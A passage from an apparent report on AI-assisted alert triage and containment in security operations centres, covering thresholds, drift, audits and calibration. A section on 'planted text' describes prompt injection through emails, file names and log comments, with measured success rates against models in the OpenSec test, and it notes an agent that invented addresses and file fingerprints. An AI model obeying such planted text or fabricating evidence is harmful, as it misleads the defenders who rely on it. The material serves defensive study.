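Each permission should also have a named person responsible for it and an expiry date, so that someone has to review the system's record before renewing it. The SOC should enforce the permissions outside the model. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent will probably obey an instruction not to disable privileged accounts, but that if the rule really matters, the agent should be unable to disable them without approval.

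### Fast attacks and costly outages

The case for automatic action rests on the speed of attacks. CrowdStrike, which sells automated response, reports that the fastest criminal intruder of 2025 took 27 seconds to move from the first compromised machine to another, an interval known as breakout time. No approval process can keep up with that, but Microsoft's automated response at QNET took 128 seconds, so it would also have been too late. The attacker at the NCSA, by contrast, had more than three hours, and an analyst who answered within ten minutes could have prevented most of the password guessing. Removing the approval step makes the most difference in attacks that take longer than the software needs to respond but less time than a person needs.

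Those who want human approval point to the damage from mistakes. Slankamenac suggests, as an illustration and not a measured rate, that company leaders might accept one or two wrong actions in every hundred for processes that can tolerate interruption. At two in every hundred, 20 of 1,000 isolations would be wrong. With the invented costs used earlier, those 20 would cost 10,000 for laptops and 400,000 for production servers.

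Both sides would restrict the AI's authority over actions that are hard to reverse or affect many systems, though Slankamenac argues that early detection achieves little if the response waits for approval. They disagree mostly about cases such as the production server, where both delay and error are expensive. The threshold for isolating that server is 91% if ten minutes of delay cost 2,000. It falls to 71% if the delay costs 8,000, and rises to 99% if the delay costs 2,000 but an outage costs 200,000.

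These calculations treat each mistake separately, but an automated system can make many mistakes at the same time. If a routine update looks like malware, the system may isolate every server that installs it, and 20 outages at once can stop a business that could have coped with 20 spread over a year. A SOC can limit this by capping the number of servers the system may isolate in an hour without approval. But ransomware also hits many machines at once, and a cap would stop the response when it was most needed. When the system reaches the cap, it should therefore immediately alert someone with the authority to raise it.

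## When a threshold goes out of date or an attacker works against it

A threshold set on last month's alerts suits this month's only if the two months are alike. Attacks may become rarer or more common, which changes the base rate. Activity may look different because staff install new software or attackers change their methods. The SOC may also switch models, edit the prompt, add a log source or rewrite a detection rule.

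Drift is a change over time in the activity that the system judges. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the same behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. Concept drift is harder to notice because it can make a threshold wrong without changing the overall pattern of the data. For example, if a company's administrators stop using a remote-control program in the same month that intruders start using it, the number of alerts about the program can stay the same even though they now indicate intrusions instead of routine administration.

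### Correcting for a new base rate

When only the base rate changes, a SOC can correct its probabilities with arithmetic. If π₀ is the old base rate and π₁ the new one,

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Suppose a developer calibrates a system on a test set in which half the cases are malicious, and a SOC then uses it on alerts of which only 1% are malicious. An alert rated at 90% has odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9/99 and the probability is about 8%. An alert in this SOC would need an uncorrected score of about 99.9% to have a 90% chance of being an attack.

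The correction keeps alerts in the same order, and in Platt scaling it changes only the constant *b*. It needs a good estimate of the new base rate. If 2% of the SOC's cases are malicious instead of 1%, the same alert has a 16% probability of being malicious. The correction also assumes that attacks and harmless alerts each look as they did in the test set, which is doubtful when a system moves to another company.

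Base rates also change within a single network. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) replayed a stream of network alerts in order and divided it into ten equal parts. The share of important alerts ranged from 1.0% to 4.4%. Given the same evidence, an alert with a 20% chance of being important in the part with the lowest share would have a 53% chance in the part with the highest share (calculated).

### CrowdStrike's test week

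CrowdStrike's triage system shows how quickly a threshold can go out of date. The system pairs a reasoning classifier with a second model that estimates confidence. Khanna and colleagues set its thresholds on two weeks of detections and tested them on the following week.

| System and tier | Precision, validation | Precision, test | Recall, validation | Recall, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, benign, high confidence | 98.0% | 90.8% | 80.0% | 64.8% |
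| Full system, malicious, high confidence | 99.0% | 98.9% | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| Label only, benign, high confidence | 98.9% | 98.3% | 7.2% | 21.8% |
| Label only, benign, medium confidence | 95.7% | 89.2% | 85.1% | 75.6% |

The first row is the tier meant for automatic closure. Errors among the closed detections rose from 2.0% to 9.2%, so 92 of every 1,000 closed detections would have been malicious instead of 20. Precision for malicious verdicts barely changed.

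The researchers attribute the fall to a shift in the data, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4.4 points between the two periods. A change in the base rate can't fully explain the fall, because more malicious detections would reduce benign precision but not benign recall, which is calculated only from benign detections. Recall also fell, so the benign detections must have become harder to recognise.

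The study also concludes that the second model makes the system more sensitive to such shifts, because the label-only model lost just 0.6 points of precision. That comparison uses a tier in which the label-only model closed very few detections. At its medium tier, where its validation recall was close to the full system's, it lost 6.5 points. The shift seems to have hurt both systems about equally when they closed a similar share of benign detections.

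Some of the fall may come from how the researchers chose the system. They kept the version of the second model with the highest benign recall at 98% precision on the validation data, then reported its performance on the same data, which inflates the validation figure. With 59,162 validation cases, luck alone is unlikely to account for a seven-point fall, but only fresh cases from the same two weeks could separate the effect of this selection from that of change over time.

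Moving the system to another SOC could change its precision far more. The published accuracy and recall of several general-purpose models imply that about 61% of a 1,000-case test sample was malicious. If error rates within each class stayed the same in a SOC where only 1% of detections are malicious, the precision of high-confidence malicious verdicts would fall from 98.9% to about 37% (calculated). Precision for closures would rise from 90.8% to 99.9%, but the system would still close about 4% of malicious detections. A 98% precision target for closures would give no protection there, because closing every detection would achieve 99%.

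### New software and new rules

A detection rule can stay the same while the harmless activity that triggers it changes. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tested an LLM that triages alerts by following written instructions. Their software repeatedly revises the instructions and accepts a version only if the LLM using it misses no attack among 100 past alerts from a large company's SOC. They then tested the accepted version on 150 later alerts of the same type.

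For alerts about programs reading stored Windows credentials, accuracy fell from 91% to 54%. One detection rule produced most of the alerts in both periods, but 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier sample, such as newly installed security tools. The system correctly dismissed 87.5% of alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. It still escalated every attack alert, so the drop in accuracy meant extra work for analysts.

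For alerts about suspicious programs starting on a computer, the system made the dangerous kind of error, which is missing attacks. It had caught all 40 past attack alerts but missed about 12 of the 60 later ones, so recall fell from 100% to 81%.

*Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, proposes graded responses to unfamiliar cases. The software takes no action on ordinary drift, flags abnormal drift, and beyond a maximum treats the classifier's verdict as wrong and reverses it. Automatic reversal would be risky in a SOC. In the credential test by Chen and colleagues, at least 86% of alerts from unfamiliar programs were harmless (calculated), so escalating unfamiliar programs is safer than treating them as malicious, which would mostly have been wrong.

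New detection rules cause a similar problem. In the main network dataset that Ndichu and Ozawa used, more than half of the rule identifiers in the later alerts were missing from the training data. A model that was never updated caught 52% of important alerts from familiar rules and 18% of those from new rules.

A system with a new model or prompt may escalate more or less readily than before, even if its accuracy is the same, so the old thresholds may no longer suit it. A SOC can run the old and new versions on the same alerts, review the cases where they disagree, and set new thresholds before the new version takes any action.

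### Testing in time order

Malware researchers had already learned that time order matters. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that published scores for Android malware detectors, some as high as 0.99 out of 1, were inflated. Some experiments trained detectors on apps newer than those in the test, and others used an unrealistic proportion of malware. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even regular retraining may not keep a detector's performance consistent.

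Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, also examined whether confidence scores stay reliable over time. They tested ten Android malware classifiers over 30 months, retraining each one every month with up to 400 newly labelled apps. On the main dataset, every classifier got worse over time. The one with the best detection score never had the most reliable confidence ranking. Letting the classifiers abstain on their least certain cases made most of them perform worse on the cases they kept.

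One classifier, CADE, is designed on the assumption that its errors will occur on apps unlike those in its training data. In this test, its errors were concentrated among apps that looked familiar, so a check for unfamiliar apps would have missed them. However, the overall decline was mild on one of three older collections and absent on the other two.

### Monitoring and recalibration

A SOC can track some signs of drift without knowing any outcomes, such as changes in the distribution of scores, the share of alerts closed and the number of records with missing fields. These signs are easy to track but ambiguous. Ndichu and Ozawa warn that a change in scores doesn't prove that the relationship between the evidence and the right verdict has changed. Updating the model can also change the scores.

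Checking outcomes is more informative. Chen and colleagues propose rebuilding the triage instructions as soon as a sample of closed alerts contains a missed attack, or when accuracy drops significantly. Suppose a SOC expects 2% of its closures to be wrong, checks 50 random ones each week, and investigates whenever it finds at least four mistakes. It would raise a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 9.2%, as in CrowdStrike's test, the SOC would notice in the first week about 69% of the time (calculated).

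Scheduled recalibration catches gradual changes that never trigger an alarm. Each recalibration has to balance how recent its data is against how much there is, because a correction fitted to one week's few confirmed attacks may reflect random variation, while one fitted to a whole year includes activity that no longer occurs. Old labels can also become wrong. In an example from Chen and colleagues, analysts used to escalate a malicious address but can dismiss it once the firewall blocks it, so their system starts again from recent cases when it updates.

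Small calibration errors matter most at the low end of the scale, where the system closes alerts. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, proves that if every stated probability is within ε of the true frequency and the system escalates everything above θ, missed attacks make up at most θ + ε of all alerts. With the earlier threshold of 0.6% and an error of up to 2 percentage points, the limit is 2.6%. If only 1% of alerts are attacks, the system could miss all of them and still be within that limit.

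### Thresholds that adjust themselves

An adaptive threshold moves as new cases arrive. Herzog and colleagues reset theirs every month to the level that would have sent an average of 400 apps a month to analysts over the previous six months. This method needs no labels and keeps the workload fairly steady, but it doesn't show whether the system is making more mistakes. As monthly arrivals fell from about 5,600 to 1,700, 400 apps went from being 7% of the total to 24% (calculated).

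Other methods learn from outcomes. Online gradient descent, for example, moves the threshold after each outcome, taking a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In Wang's tests on simulated jet-engine wear, a fixed threshold lost 0.42 more per step than the best choice, while three adaptive methods lost between 0.16 and 0.23 more. After the data changed, the adaptive methods took 142 to 267 steps to settle. A SOC may wait months for that many confirmed outcomes, and the tests didn't include an attacker trying to influence the threshold.

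Wang's procedure also adjusts the threshold only after the system has called the LLM for a closer look. If the threshold is too high and the system lets a fault pass, that case does not correct the threshold.

The same gap can corrupt recalibration in a SOC. In the earlier calibration example, 52 of the 1,000 alerts rated at 5% were attacks. If the SOC closes all 1,000 without checking and records them as harmless, its next calibration set will show no attacks in that group. Recalibration will then lower the group's probability from 5% to zero, and the system will look more certain without any new evidence. Containment can also lead to wrong records, because isolating a machine may stop an attack before it produces clear evidence, and an analyst may then record the alert as a false alarm.

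Each label needs a note of how the SOC obtained it, and alerts closed without a check should not count as harmless. Checking a random sample of closed alerts fills in the missing cases. Labels from the cases the system was least certain about are useful for training, but Herzog and colleagues point out that they are not representative enough to estimate performance on the cases it accepted.

Even correct labels can make a system worse at detecting some attacks. Ndichu and Ozawa first tested a system without updates, setting thresholds to allow 1,000 false alarms per million harmless events. In four tests, the later rates ranged from 1,084 to 3,433 per million, although the highest rate came from only 14 false alarms. They then let the system request labels when its scores changed, and updated the model with those labels. Half the requests were for alerts near the threshold and half were for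 the highest-scoring alerts.

On the main network dataset, the update raised recall from 36% to 40%. The updated model caught 3,000 important alerts that the original had missed, but it missed 2,328 (40%) of those the original had caught. False alarms rose by 151%. Recall improved for new detection rules but fell for familiar ones. In the other three tests, the updated models missed few or none of the alerts that the originals had caught.

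A safeguarded version accepted an update only if it did no worse on older labelled cases. On the main dataset, it rejected all 71 proposed updates, so the SOC would have labelled 3,550 cases for no benefit. On another dataset, it cut false alarms from 522 to 471 but missed two more attacks. A SOC considering an update should therefore compare overall recall and also list the attacks that the update would cause it to miss.

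### Attackers who learn the threshold

Attackers can estimate a threshold by buying the same product or observing which actions get a machine isolated. They can then divide an attack into steps that each score too low to matter. Combining the signals for each account helps. With the risk formula described earlier, ten independent signals of weight 0.05 give a risk of 40%, although none would attract attention alone. An intruder can respond by spreading the steps over several accounts or waiting until the system discards old signals.

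An attacker can also do the opposite and flood the queue with false alerts. The invented six-analyst SOC from earlier can review 216 cases a day, so 200 convincing false alerts leave time for only 16 other cases. A threshold that adjusts to keep the workload constant makes this tactic easier, because it rises as the false alerts arrive, and the real attack's score may then fall below it. The SOC can group alerts with a common source into one case and reserve some reviews for alerts on its critical servers.

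Random review makes both tactics less predictable. If analysts check 2% of closed alerts at random, an attack that produces 50 of them has a 64% chance of having at least one checked, compared with 10% for an attack that produces five. Random review therefore works better against long campaigns than short ones, and the analyst still has to recognise the attack.

### Planted text

An LLM that investigates an attack has to read material the attacker may have written, including emails, file names and commands recorded in logs. The attacker can plant text in this material to influence the model, which is called prompt injection. Barnes included prompt injections in the simulated incidents of OpenSec, his test of when models choose to contain machines. Crude attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded in 0% to 7% of episodes, and complex or multilingual ones in 0% to 10%. Text written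 to fit the context of the incident succeeded in 15% to 25%, depending on the model.

These rates are too uncertain to rank the models, and the measure is imprecise. Planted text counts as successful when the model uses a name that appeared only in that text, so the count may include cases where the model merely searched the logs for the name. It would not include cases where the text persuaded a model to do nothing.

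Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited longest before containing machines, but planted contextual text still influenced it in 20% of episodes. The rate was 37.5% for the small model that Barnes trained on the test's scores, even though the scoring deducted two points for each violation. He describes that training as preliminary.

Weighting evidence by its source limits how far an attacker can mislead the system with planted text. Suppose a script on the production server contains a comment saying it is part of planned maintenance. If, to use invented frequencies, such comments appear in 40% of harmless cases and 2% of attacks, the comment lowers the probability of an attack from 85% to 22%. Once attackers learn this and add the comment to half of their scripts, its likelihood ratio becomes 1.25, and it should instead raise the probability slightly, from 85% to 88%. A record in the IT department's change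 calendar keeps more of its value as evidence, provided the intruder can't edit the calendar.

Barnes has not yet analysed whether models give more weight to the evidence that OpenSec labels as more trustworthy. During development, he noticed that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic source labels. Labels may therefore make a model more likely to act without making it better at judging evidence. Software outside the model can enforce a firmer rule, such as never closing an alert or isolating a server based only on text an attacker could have written.

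### Provoking a shutdown

Barnes also expects attackers to use planted text to make defenders contain the wrong systems. An attacker could cause an outage without breaking into a server, by making it look compromised so that the SOC disconnects it. Lowering the isolation threshold catches more attacks but also makes false evidence more effective, so the new threshold may produce more false alarms than an estimate based on past ones.

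An hourly cap on isolated servers limits the damage, but an attacker could still disrupt the company by provoking other kinds of action. A daily budget for all the disruption the AI system causes automatically would be a broader limit. With the invented costs used earlier, a budget of 20,000 would cover isolating 40 laptops or one production server. Further actions would need a person's approval.

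An attacker who knows about the budget could use it up with false evidence and then begin the real attack. The SOC can make this harder by keeping separate budgets for laptops and servers, reserving part of each for cases with verified evidence, and alerting a senior analyst when half of a budget is gone. Neither *REFINE* nor OpenSec tests such an attacker. Chen and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion, and the attacker in OpenSec follows a fixed sequence of stages. A SOC would therefore need its own offensive-security team to try to beat these limits.

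## Finding out whether past decisions were right

A SOC learns whether an alert was a real attack mainly by investigating it. When an AI system does triage, the SOC mostly investigates the alerts the system escalated. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. If the system escalates 100 attacks and closes an unknown number of others, the SOC's records will include only the 100 it escalated, and recall calculated from those records will be 100%.

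Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers already knew it as verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who test positive on a quick screening, they rarely find out which sick patients the screening missed. Similarly, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a lender sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan.

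Some missed attacks come to light later because they have noticeable effects, such as a ransom demand or a call from a customer whose data has leaked. If an intruder quietly reads email for a year, the attack may never be counted as missed.

Collecting more records in the same way doesn't help. With 10,000 unchecked closures and 100 known attacks, recall could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets single estimates from such data only by assuming that, among cases that look alike in the records, whether somebody checked a case is unrelated to its true outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. A SOC's ordinary records are likely to violate both assumptions. An analyst might reopen a closed alert because of a conversation that nobody wrote down, and perhaps nobody looks at alerts the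 system rates below 0.6%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision.

### Auditing closed alerts

A random audit satisfies both conditions, because chance alone determines which closures somebody checks. Suppose that the AI system closed 10,000 alerts last month, and that the SOC investigates 500 of them chosen at random and finds that 2 were attacks. That is 0.4% of the sample, so the best estimate is 40 missed attacks among the 10,000. The 95% interval is wide, from about 5 to 144, because the audit found only two attacks.

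If escalation caught 100 attacks in the same month, the estimated recall is 100/140, or 71%. The interval for missed attacks gives a range of 41% to 95% for recall. About 99.6% of the closures were correct, so a SOC that tracked only that figure would not notice that it was missing more than a quarter of attacks.

Audits take a lot of analyst time. Khanna and colleagues estimate that an analyst spends about an hour reviewing each detection, so 500 reviews would take about 500 hours, or 83 days for an analyst who spends six hours a day on them. The SOC also has to finish the reviews before it deletes the logs.

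Checking riskier closures more often finds more attacks for the same effort, but the estimate then needs weights. Suppose the SOC checks 250 of the 1,000 closed alerts with the highest malice probabilities and 250 of the other 9,000. It finds 8 attacks in the first group and 1 in the second. Treating these as nine finds in a simple random sample of 500 would give 180 missed attacks, which is far too many because the audit deliberately overrepresents risky alerts. Each checked alert should instead count for the number of closures it represents, which is 4 in the first group (1,000/250) and 36 in the second (9,000/250). The estimate is then 8 × 4 + 1 × 36, or 68. In general,

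missed attacks ≈ Σ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the audited alerts,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if alert *i* was an attack and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that the audit would select it.

More than half of that estimate comes from a single low-risk alert. Without that find, the estimate would have been 32. Most reviews in the low-risk group find nothing, but if they stopped, πᵢ would be zero for that group and the audit would provide no information about its 9,000 closures. Those closures include any attacks that the system was most confident were harmless.

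Differences between analysts can also reveal some missed attacks. Suppose two analysts receive alerts at random. One escalates 8% of them, and investigators confirm attacks in 1.2% of all her alerts. The other escalates 3%, and investigators confirm attacks in 0.9% of all his alerts. Since the two sets of alerts should be alike, he has probably closed attacks that make up at least 0.3% of his alerts. This comparison can't reveal attacks that both analysts would close. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which develops this idea, calculating the full error rate this way takes very strong assumptions.

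### When analysts get the label wrong

The audit so far assumes the reviewers' verdicts are correct. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how reliable such verdicts are by giving 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases from its own alerts, with their usual tools and about five minutes per case. Of the 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) matched the researchers' answers. Three analysts dismissed an alert about a machine contacting an attacker's control server. On average across the six cases, two analysts who both answered gave the same verdict about 78% of the time (calculated from the individual answers).

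If the reviewers in the hypothetical audit also overlooked a quarter of attacks, the estimate of 40 missed attacks would rise to 53. That may be too high, because reviewers who spend an hour on each alert should judge it more accurately than those who spend five minutes.

Mistakes in the other direction matter even when they are rare. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless alert in 500 as an attack, they should expect about one false find in the audit, and correcting for it lowers the estimate from 40 to about 20. A second analyst can recheck both finds in a couple of hours, whereas rechecking the 498 alerts that the first reviewer cleared would take almost as much work as the original audit.

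Analysts can also be right without knowing why. Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts in the study came with a correct explanation. Eleven analysts recognised harmless traffic from software developers, but only one could say what had caused the alert. An auditor should therefore have to name the evidence for each verdict, so that somebody else can check it.

Even the official answer can be doubtful. In one of the six cases, a device made the routine connection that Windows uses to check whether it is online. Moosmann and colleagues classify the case as a false positive, but in a footnote they write that this device should never have produced such traffic and call the case "a true alarm". If the footnote is right, the analysts' score drops from 60 to 54 out of 72 (calculated). Both descriptions could be defensible, since the rule may have correctly detected something abnormal that no attacker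 caused.

Alahmadi and colleagues help explain such disagreements with a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 people from seven SOCs. Of the 20 surveyed, 15 agreed that they often have to decide whether an alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. The interviews suggest that these decisions depend partly on an analyst's employer. Companies that monitor other firms' networks may report anything suspicious for fear of looking incompetent or being fined, and a customer who already knows about the activity may call the same alert a false positive. In one SOC, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. The networking team, who sat next to them, had not known about it either.

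That study did not have several analysts judge the same alerts, so it doesn't measure how often analysts disagree. The "99%" in its title is one interviewee's description of his SOC's alerts, not a measurement.

### Measuring agreement

The share of alerts on which two reviewers agree is a misleading measure when attacks are rare, because they will agree on nearly all the harmless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

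κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 alerts. They both call 10 of them attacks and 970 harmless, and each calls another 10 attacks that the other calls harmless. They agree on 98% of alerts. Chance alone would produce 96.1% agreement, so κ is only 0.49.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that kappa falls when one category dominates, as is normal in security data, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean poor work. The counts are more useful for an audit. At least one reviewer saw an attack in 30 alerts, but the reviewers agreed on only 10 of them. A senior analyst should examine the other 20.

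### What to record with each label

Some disagreements are about definitions. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a SOC whose policy is to dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing systems. Another SOC might count each of those dismissals as a missed attack. A single "malicious or harmless" label can't work for both SOCs, so the record should show separately whether the rule matched correctly, whether an attacker was involved and whether the attack succeeded.

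Authorised penetration tests need their own category. If 20 of the 100 escalated "attacks" in the invented audit were tests, the SOC caught 80 real ones, and estimated recall falls from 71% to 67%. The tests are still informative. The system was right to close an alert from a test if it did so because it found the test in the calendar, but if it closed the alert because the activity looked harmless, it might do the same with a real intruder.

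Verdicts also change. An address that looked harmless in March may turn out in May to belong to a criminal group. If two more of the 500 audited alerts prove malicious this way, the estimate of missed attacks doubles to 80. The SOC should keep both verdicts with their dates, so that it can see what happened and what anyone could have known at the time. When it compares months, it should use the verdicts available after the same delay for each. Otherwise, recent months will look better simply because less has come to light about them.

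Finally, the SOC should record whether the analyst saw the AI system's answer before labelling an alert. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of attacks when they judge alerts independently, but only 60% after reading the AI's explanation of why an alert is harmless. If there were 40 attacks among the 10,000 closures, the audit's estimate would average 36 in the first case and 24 in the second, so automation bias would make the AI look better than it is. The SOC can avoid this by hiding the AI's verdict and mixing the audited alerts with ordinary escalated ones, so that reviewers don't know which ones the system closed. The problem gets worse if the system later learns from these labels, and Albanese and colleagues call for safeguards against feedback loops that reinforce incorrect reasoning.

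### A response can erase its own test

Auditors can often determine whether a closed alert reflected a real attack because the evidence still exists. Containment is harder to evaluate because it changes what happens next. If the SOC isolates a finance laptop and sees no further suspicious activity, isolation may have stopped an attack, the attack may have failed for some other reason, or there may never have been one.

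The laptop's silence after isolation is therefore weak evidence that the activity was harmless. The probability of malice was 85% before the isolation. If an isolated laptop stays quiet in 95% of attacks and in all harmless cases (invented figures), an hour of silence lowers that probability only to 84%. If the laptop had stayed connected, 80% of attacks might have produced further activity within the hour, and the same silence would have lowered the probability to 53%.

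*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in bail decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime if released. Analysts can go back and check the closed alerts, but nobody can check these outcomes because they never happened.

An analyst may still be able to establish whether the laptop's activity was malicious by reading the script. Whether isolation was better than the alternatives is a separate question. Its benefit is

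loss if the laptop stays connected − loss if the SOC isolates it,

and only one of the two losses ever occurs. The script may be malware, yet isolation may have achieved nothing because the intruder had already stolen a password and left. Or the script may be harmless, and isolating the laptop may still have been the right decision. At 85%, with the costs used earlier, isolating costs 75 on average and asking first costs 1,750. A SOC that judged each decision only by how it turned out would count many sound decisions as mistakes.

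Averages over many cases are more informative, but simply comparing isolated machines with the rest can be badly misleading. Suppose intruders reach a second machine in 12% of cases where the system isolated the first one and in 2% of cases where it did not. The gap is more likely to arise because the system isolates the machines with the strongest signs of attack than because isolation makes matters worse.

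### Five ways to test a decision

The table compares five ways to get better evidence.

| Method | Uses current alerts? | Is the truth known in advance? | Shows what an action achieves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Yes | No | No |
| Replay of recorded incidents | No | Mostly | No |
| Attacks inserted into live operations | Yes, alongside the inserted ones | For the inserted attacks | Rarely |
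| Test replica of the network | No | Yes | Yes, within the replica |
| Randomised assignment | Yes | No | Yes, on average |

In **shadow running**, the AI system assesses live alerts, but its recommendations have no effect and analysts don't see them. The SOC learns how many alerts the system would have closed and which machines it would have isolated, without risking an outage. If the system and the analysts disagree on 300 of 10,000 alerts, reviewing those 300 shows who was right more often. That review misses attacks when both would have closed the alert, so the SOC must also check a random sample of the alerts on which they agreed. Shadow running also doesn't show how analysts would behave once they could see the AI's advice.

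One shortcut, proposed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, is to fill in missing labels by assuming that experts are right whenever they consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a similar approach in simulations based on child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is visible only if a worker follows up the call. The approach did better than the alternatives in every scenario except one, which the paper calls its failure mode. In a SOC, the method would copy any mistake that all the analysts share, and those are the mistakes an audit most needs to find.

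Albanese and colleagues ran a small comparison that resembles shadow running. An AI agent processed ten real tickets from a university SOC, and researchers then investigated the same tickets by hand. The agent found relevant threat intelligence for eight. For the other two, it produced false or irrelevant leads, in some cases inventing addresses or file fingerprints and looking them up. If the same people handled both rounds, the agent's report could have influenced the manual investigation. Doing the manual work first would have avoided that.

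**Replay** feeds recorded logs through the SOC's software as if the events were happening again, which makes it easy to compare models, prompts and thresholds on the same incident. ALERT-BENCH uses this method. Its labels come from notes on what the simulated attackers did, and any alert that matches none of those notes counts as harmless, so an agent that correctly spotted an undocumented attack step would lose points. Tsegai and colleagues chose their main scenario because it had the fewest alerts of the eight available, which made repeated tests practical, but the scenario may not be typical.

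A SOC that replays its own past incidents has the selective labels problem again, since it can replay only the attacks it discovered. Also, if the AI system isolates a machine halfway through a replay, the recorded intruder's actions don't change, so replay can test whether the system recognises an attack but not whether its response would have worked.

**Inserting simulated attacks** into live operations measures missed attacks directly, because the SOC knows which attacks it inserted. Kersten and colleagues used this method to study junior analysts, since real attacks were too rare. They replayed recorded traffic from ten attacks into a working SOC's network sensors, after changing the times and target addresses to fit the customers' networks. This produced 22 attack alerts, which they mixed with 178 ordinary ones. The same method would work for an AI system. In an invented example, a system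 that closed 6 of 50 inserted attacks would have a 12% miss rate on attacks of that kind, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%.

That result applies only to attacks like the inserted ones, and attacks that the SOC's staff can think of may be easier to catch than the ones they can't. The test can also penalize the AI for a reasonable decision. Kersten and colleagues never actually attacked the target computers, so a system that searched those computers for traces would find none and might reasonably conclude that the attack had failed. If the system can isolate machines by itself, an inserted attack could cut off a real employee, so the SOC needs a way to intercept the response.

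A **test replica** is a copy of part of the network in which the SOC can run the same attack twice, once with the response and once without. This comes closest to observing both outcomes. Suppose a scripted intruder reaches the database in 30 of 40 runs when the laptop stays connected and in 9 of 40 when the defender isolates it. Isolation prevents the intruder from reaching the database in about half of the runs. Hammar and Stadler's emulated network of 31 components, described earlier, could support such a comparison. But a scripted intruder may not change plans as a person would. Nobody relies on a replica for real work such as payroll, so the test reveals little about the harm an outage would cause. It also can't show how often such attacks happen.

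**Randomised assignment** measures the effect of an action in real operations. For each eligible alert, the software randomly chooses between two responses, such as isolating a laptop immediately and asking an analyst first. Chance makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their losses reflects the choice of response. The SOC doesn't need to know which alerts were attacks, as long as it measures losses the same way in both groups.

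The best place for such a trial is near the action threshold, where the two choices have nearly the same expected cost. At the laptop's threshold of 18%, both have an expected cost of 410. Between 14% and 22%, the worse choice adds at most about 100 to the expected cost (using the invented costs from earlier). A trial in this range can reveal errors in those estimates at little extra expected cost.

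Suppose the SOC randomises 400 such alerts. An intruder reaches a second machine in 12 of the 200 cases where it asked first and in 4 of the 200 where it isolated the laptop immediately. Immediate isolation reduces the spread by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8 points. The result wouldn't apply to servers or to alerts rated at 60%. If one attack affects several laptops, they should all get the same response, because isolating one could alert the intruder or protect the others. The phishing trial described earlier randomised which analysts saw the AI's verdicts, so it measured the effect on their work rather than the effect of a response.

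Randomising is unacceptable when the SOC has good reason to believe that one choice is much worse. The earlier costs rule out a trial on laptops rated at 95%, where asking first is far too slow, and on production servers rated at 60%, where immediate isolation is far too expensive. The SOC should also exclude irreversible actions and machines on which people's safety depends, such as hospital equipment, even when the estimated costs are close. An error in those estimates could do serious harm before anyone had enough cases to notice it.

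## Measuring calibration at the threshold

Once a SOC has reliable outcomes for a set of past alerts, it can compare them with the probabilities its AI system assigned. The usual summary scores average over all alerts, so they can be good even when the probabilities near an action threshold are wrong.

### Three overall scores

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the SOC sorts alerts into bins by stated probability and computes

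ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*o*ₖ − *p̄*ₖ|.

Bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* alerts, *o*ₖ is the share of them that were attacks, and *p̄*ₖ is their average stated probability. The other two scores need no bins. If *p*ᵢ is the probability stated for alert *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

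Lower is better for all three metrics. The Brier score and log loss also improve when the system better separates malicious alerts from harmless ones. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a single harmless alert rated as exactly 100% likely to be malicious makes it infinite.

Suppose a system rates 10,000 alerts. It gives 9,900 of them a 1% probability of being an attack, and 99 of those are attacks, which matches the prediction. It gives the other 100 a 99% probability, but only 70 are attacks. This 29-point gap affects 1% of alerts, so the expected calibration error is 0.01 × 0.29, or 0.0029. If the security operations center isolates the machine behind every alert rated above 91%, three in ten isolations are wrong.

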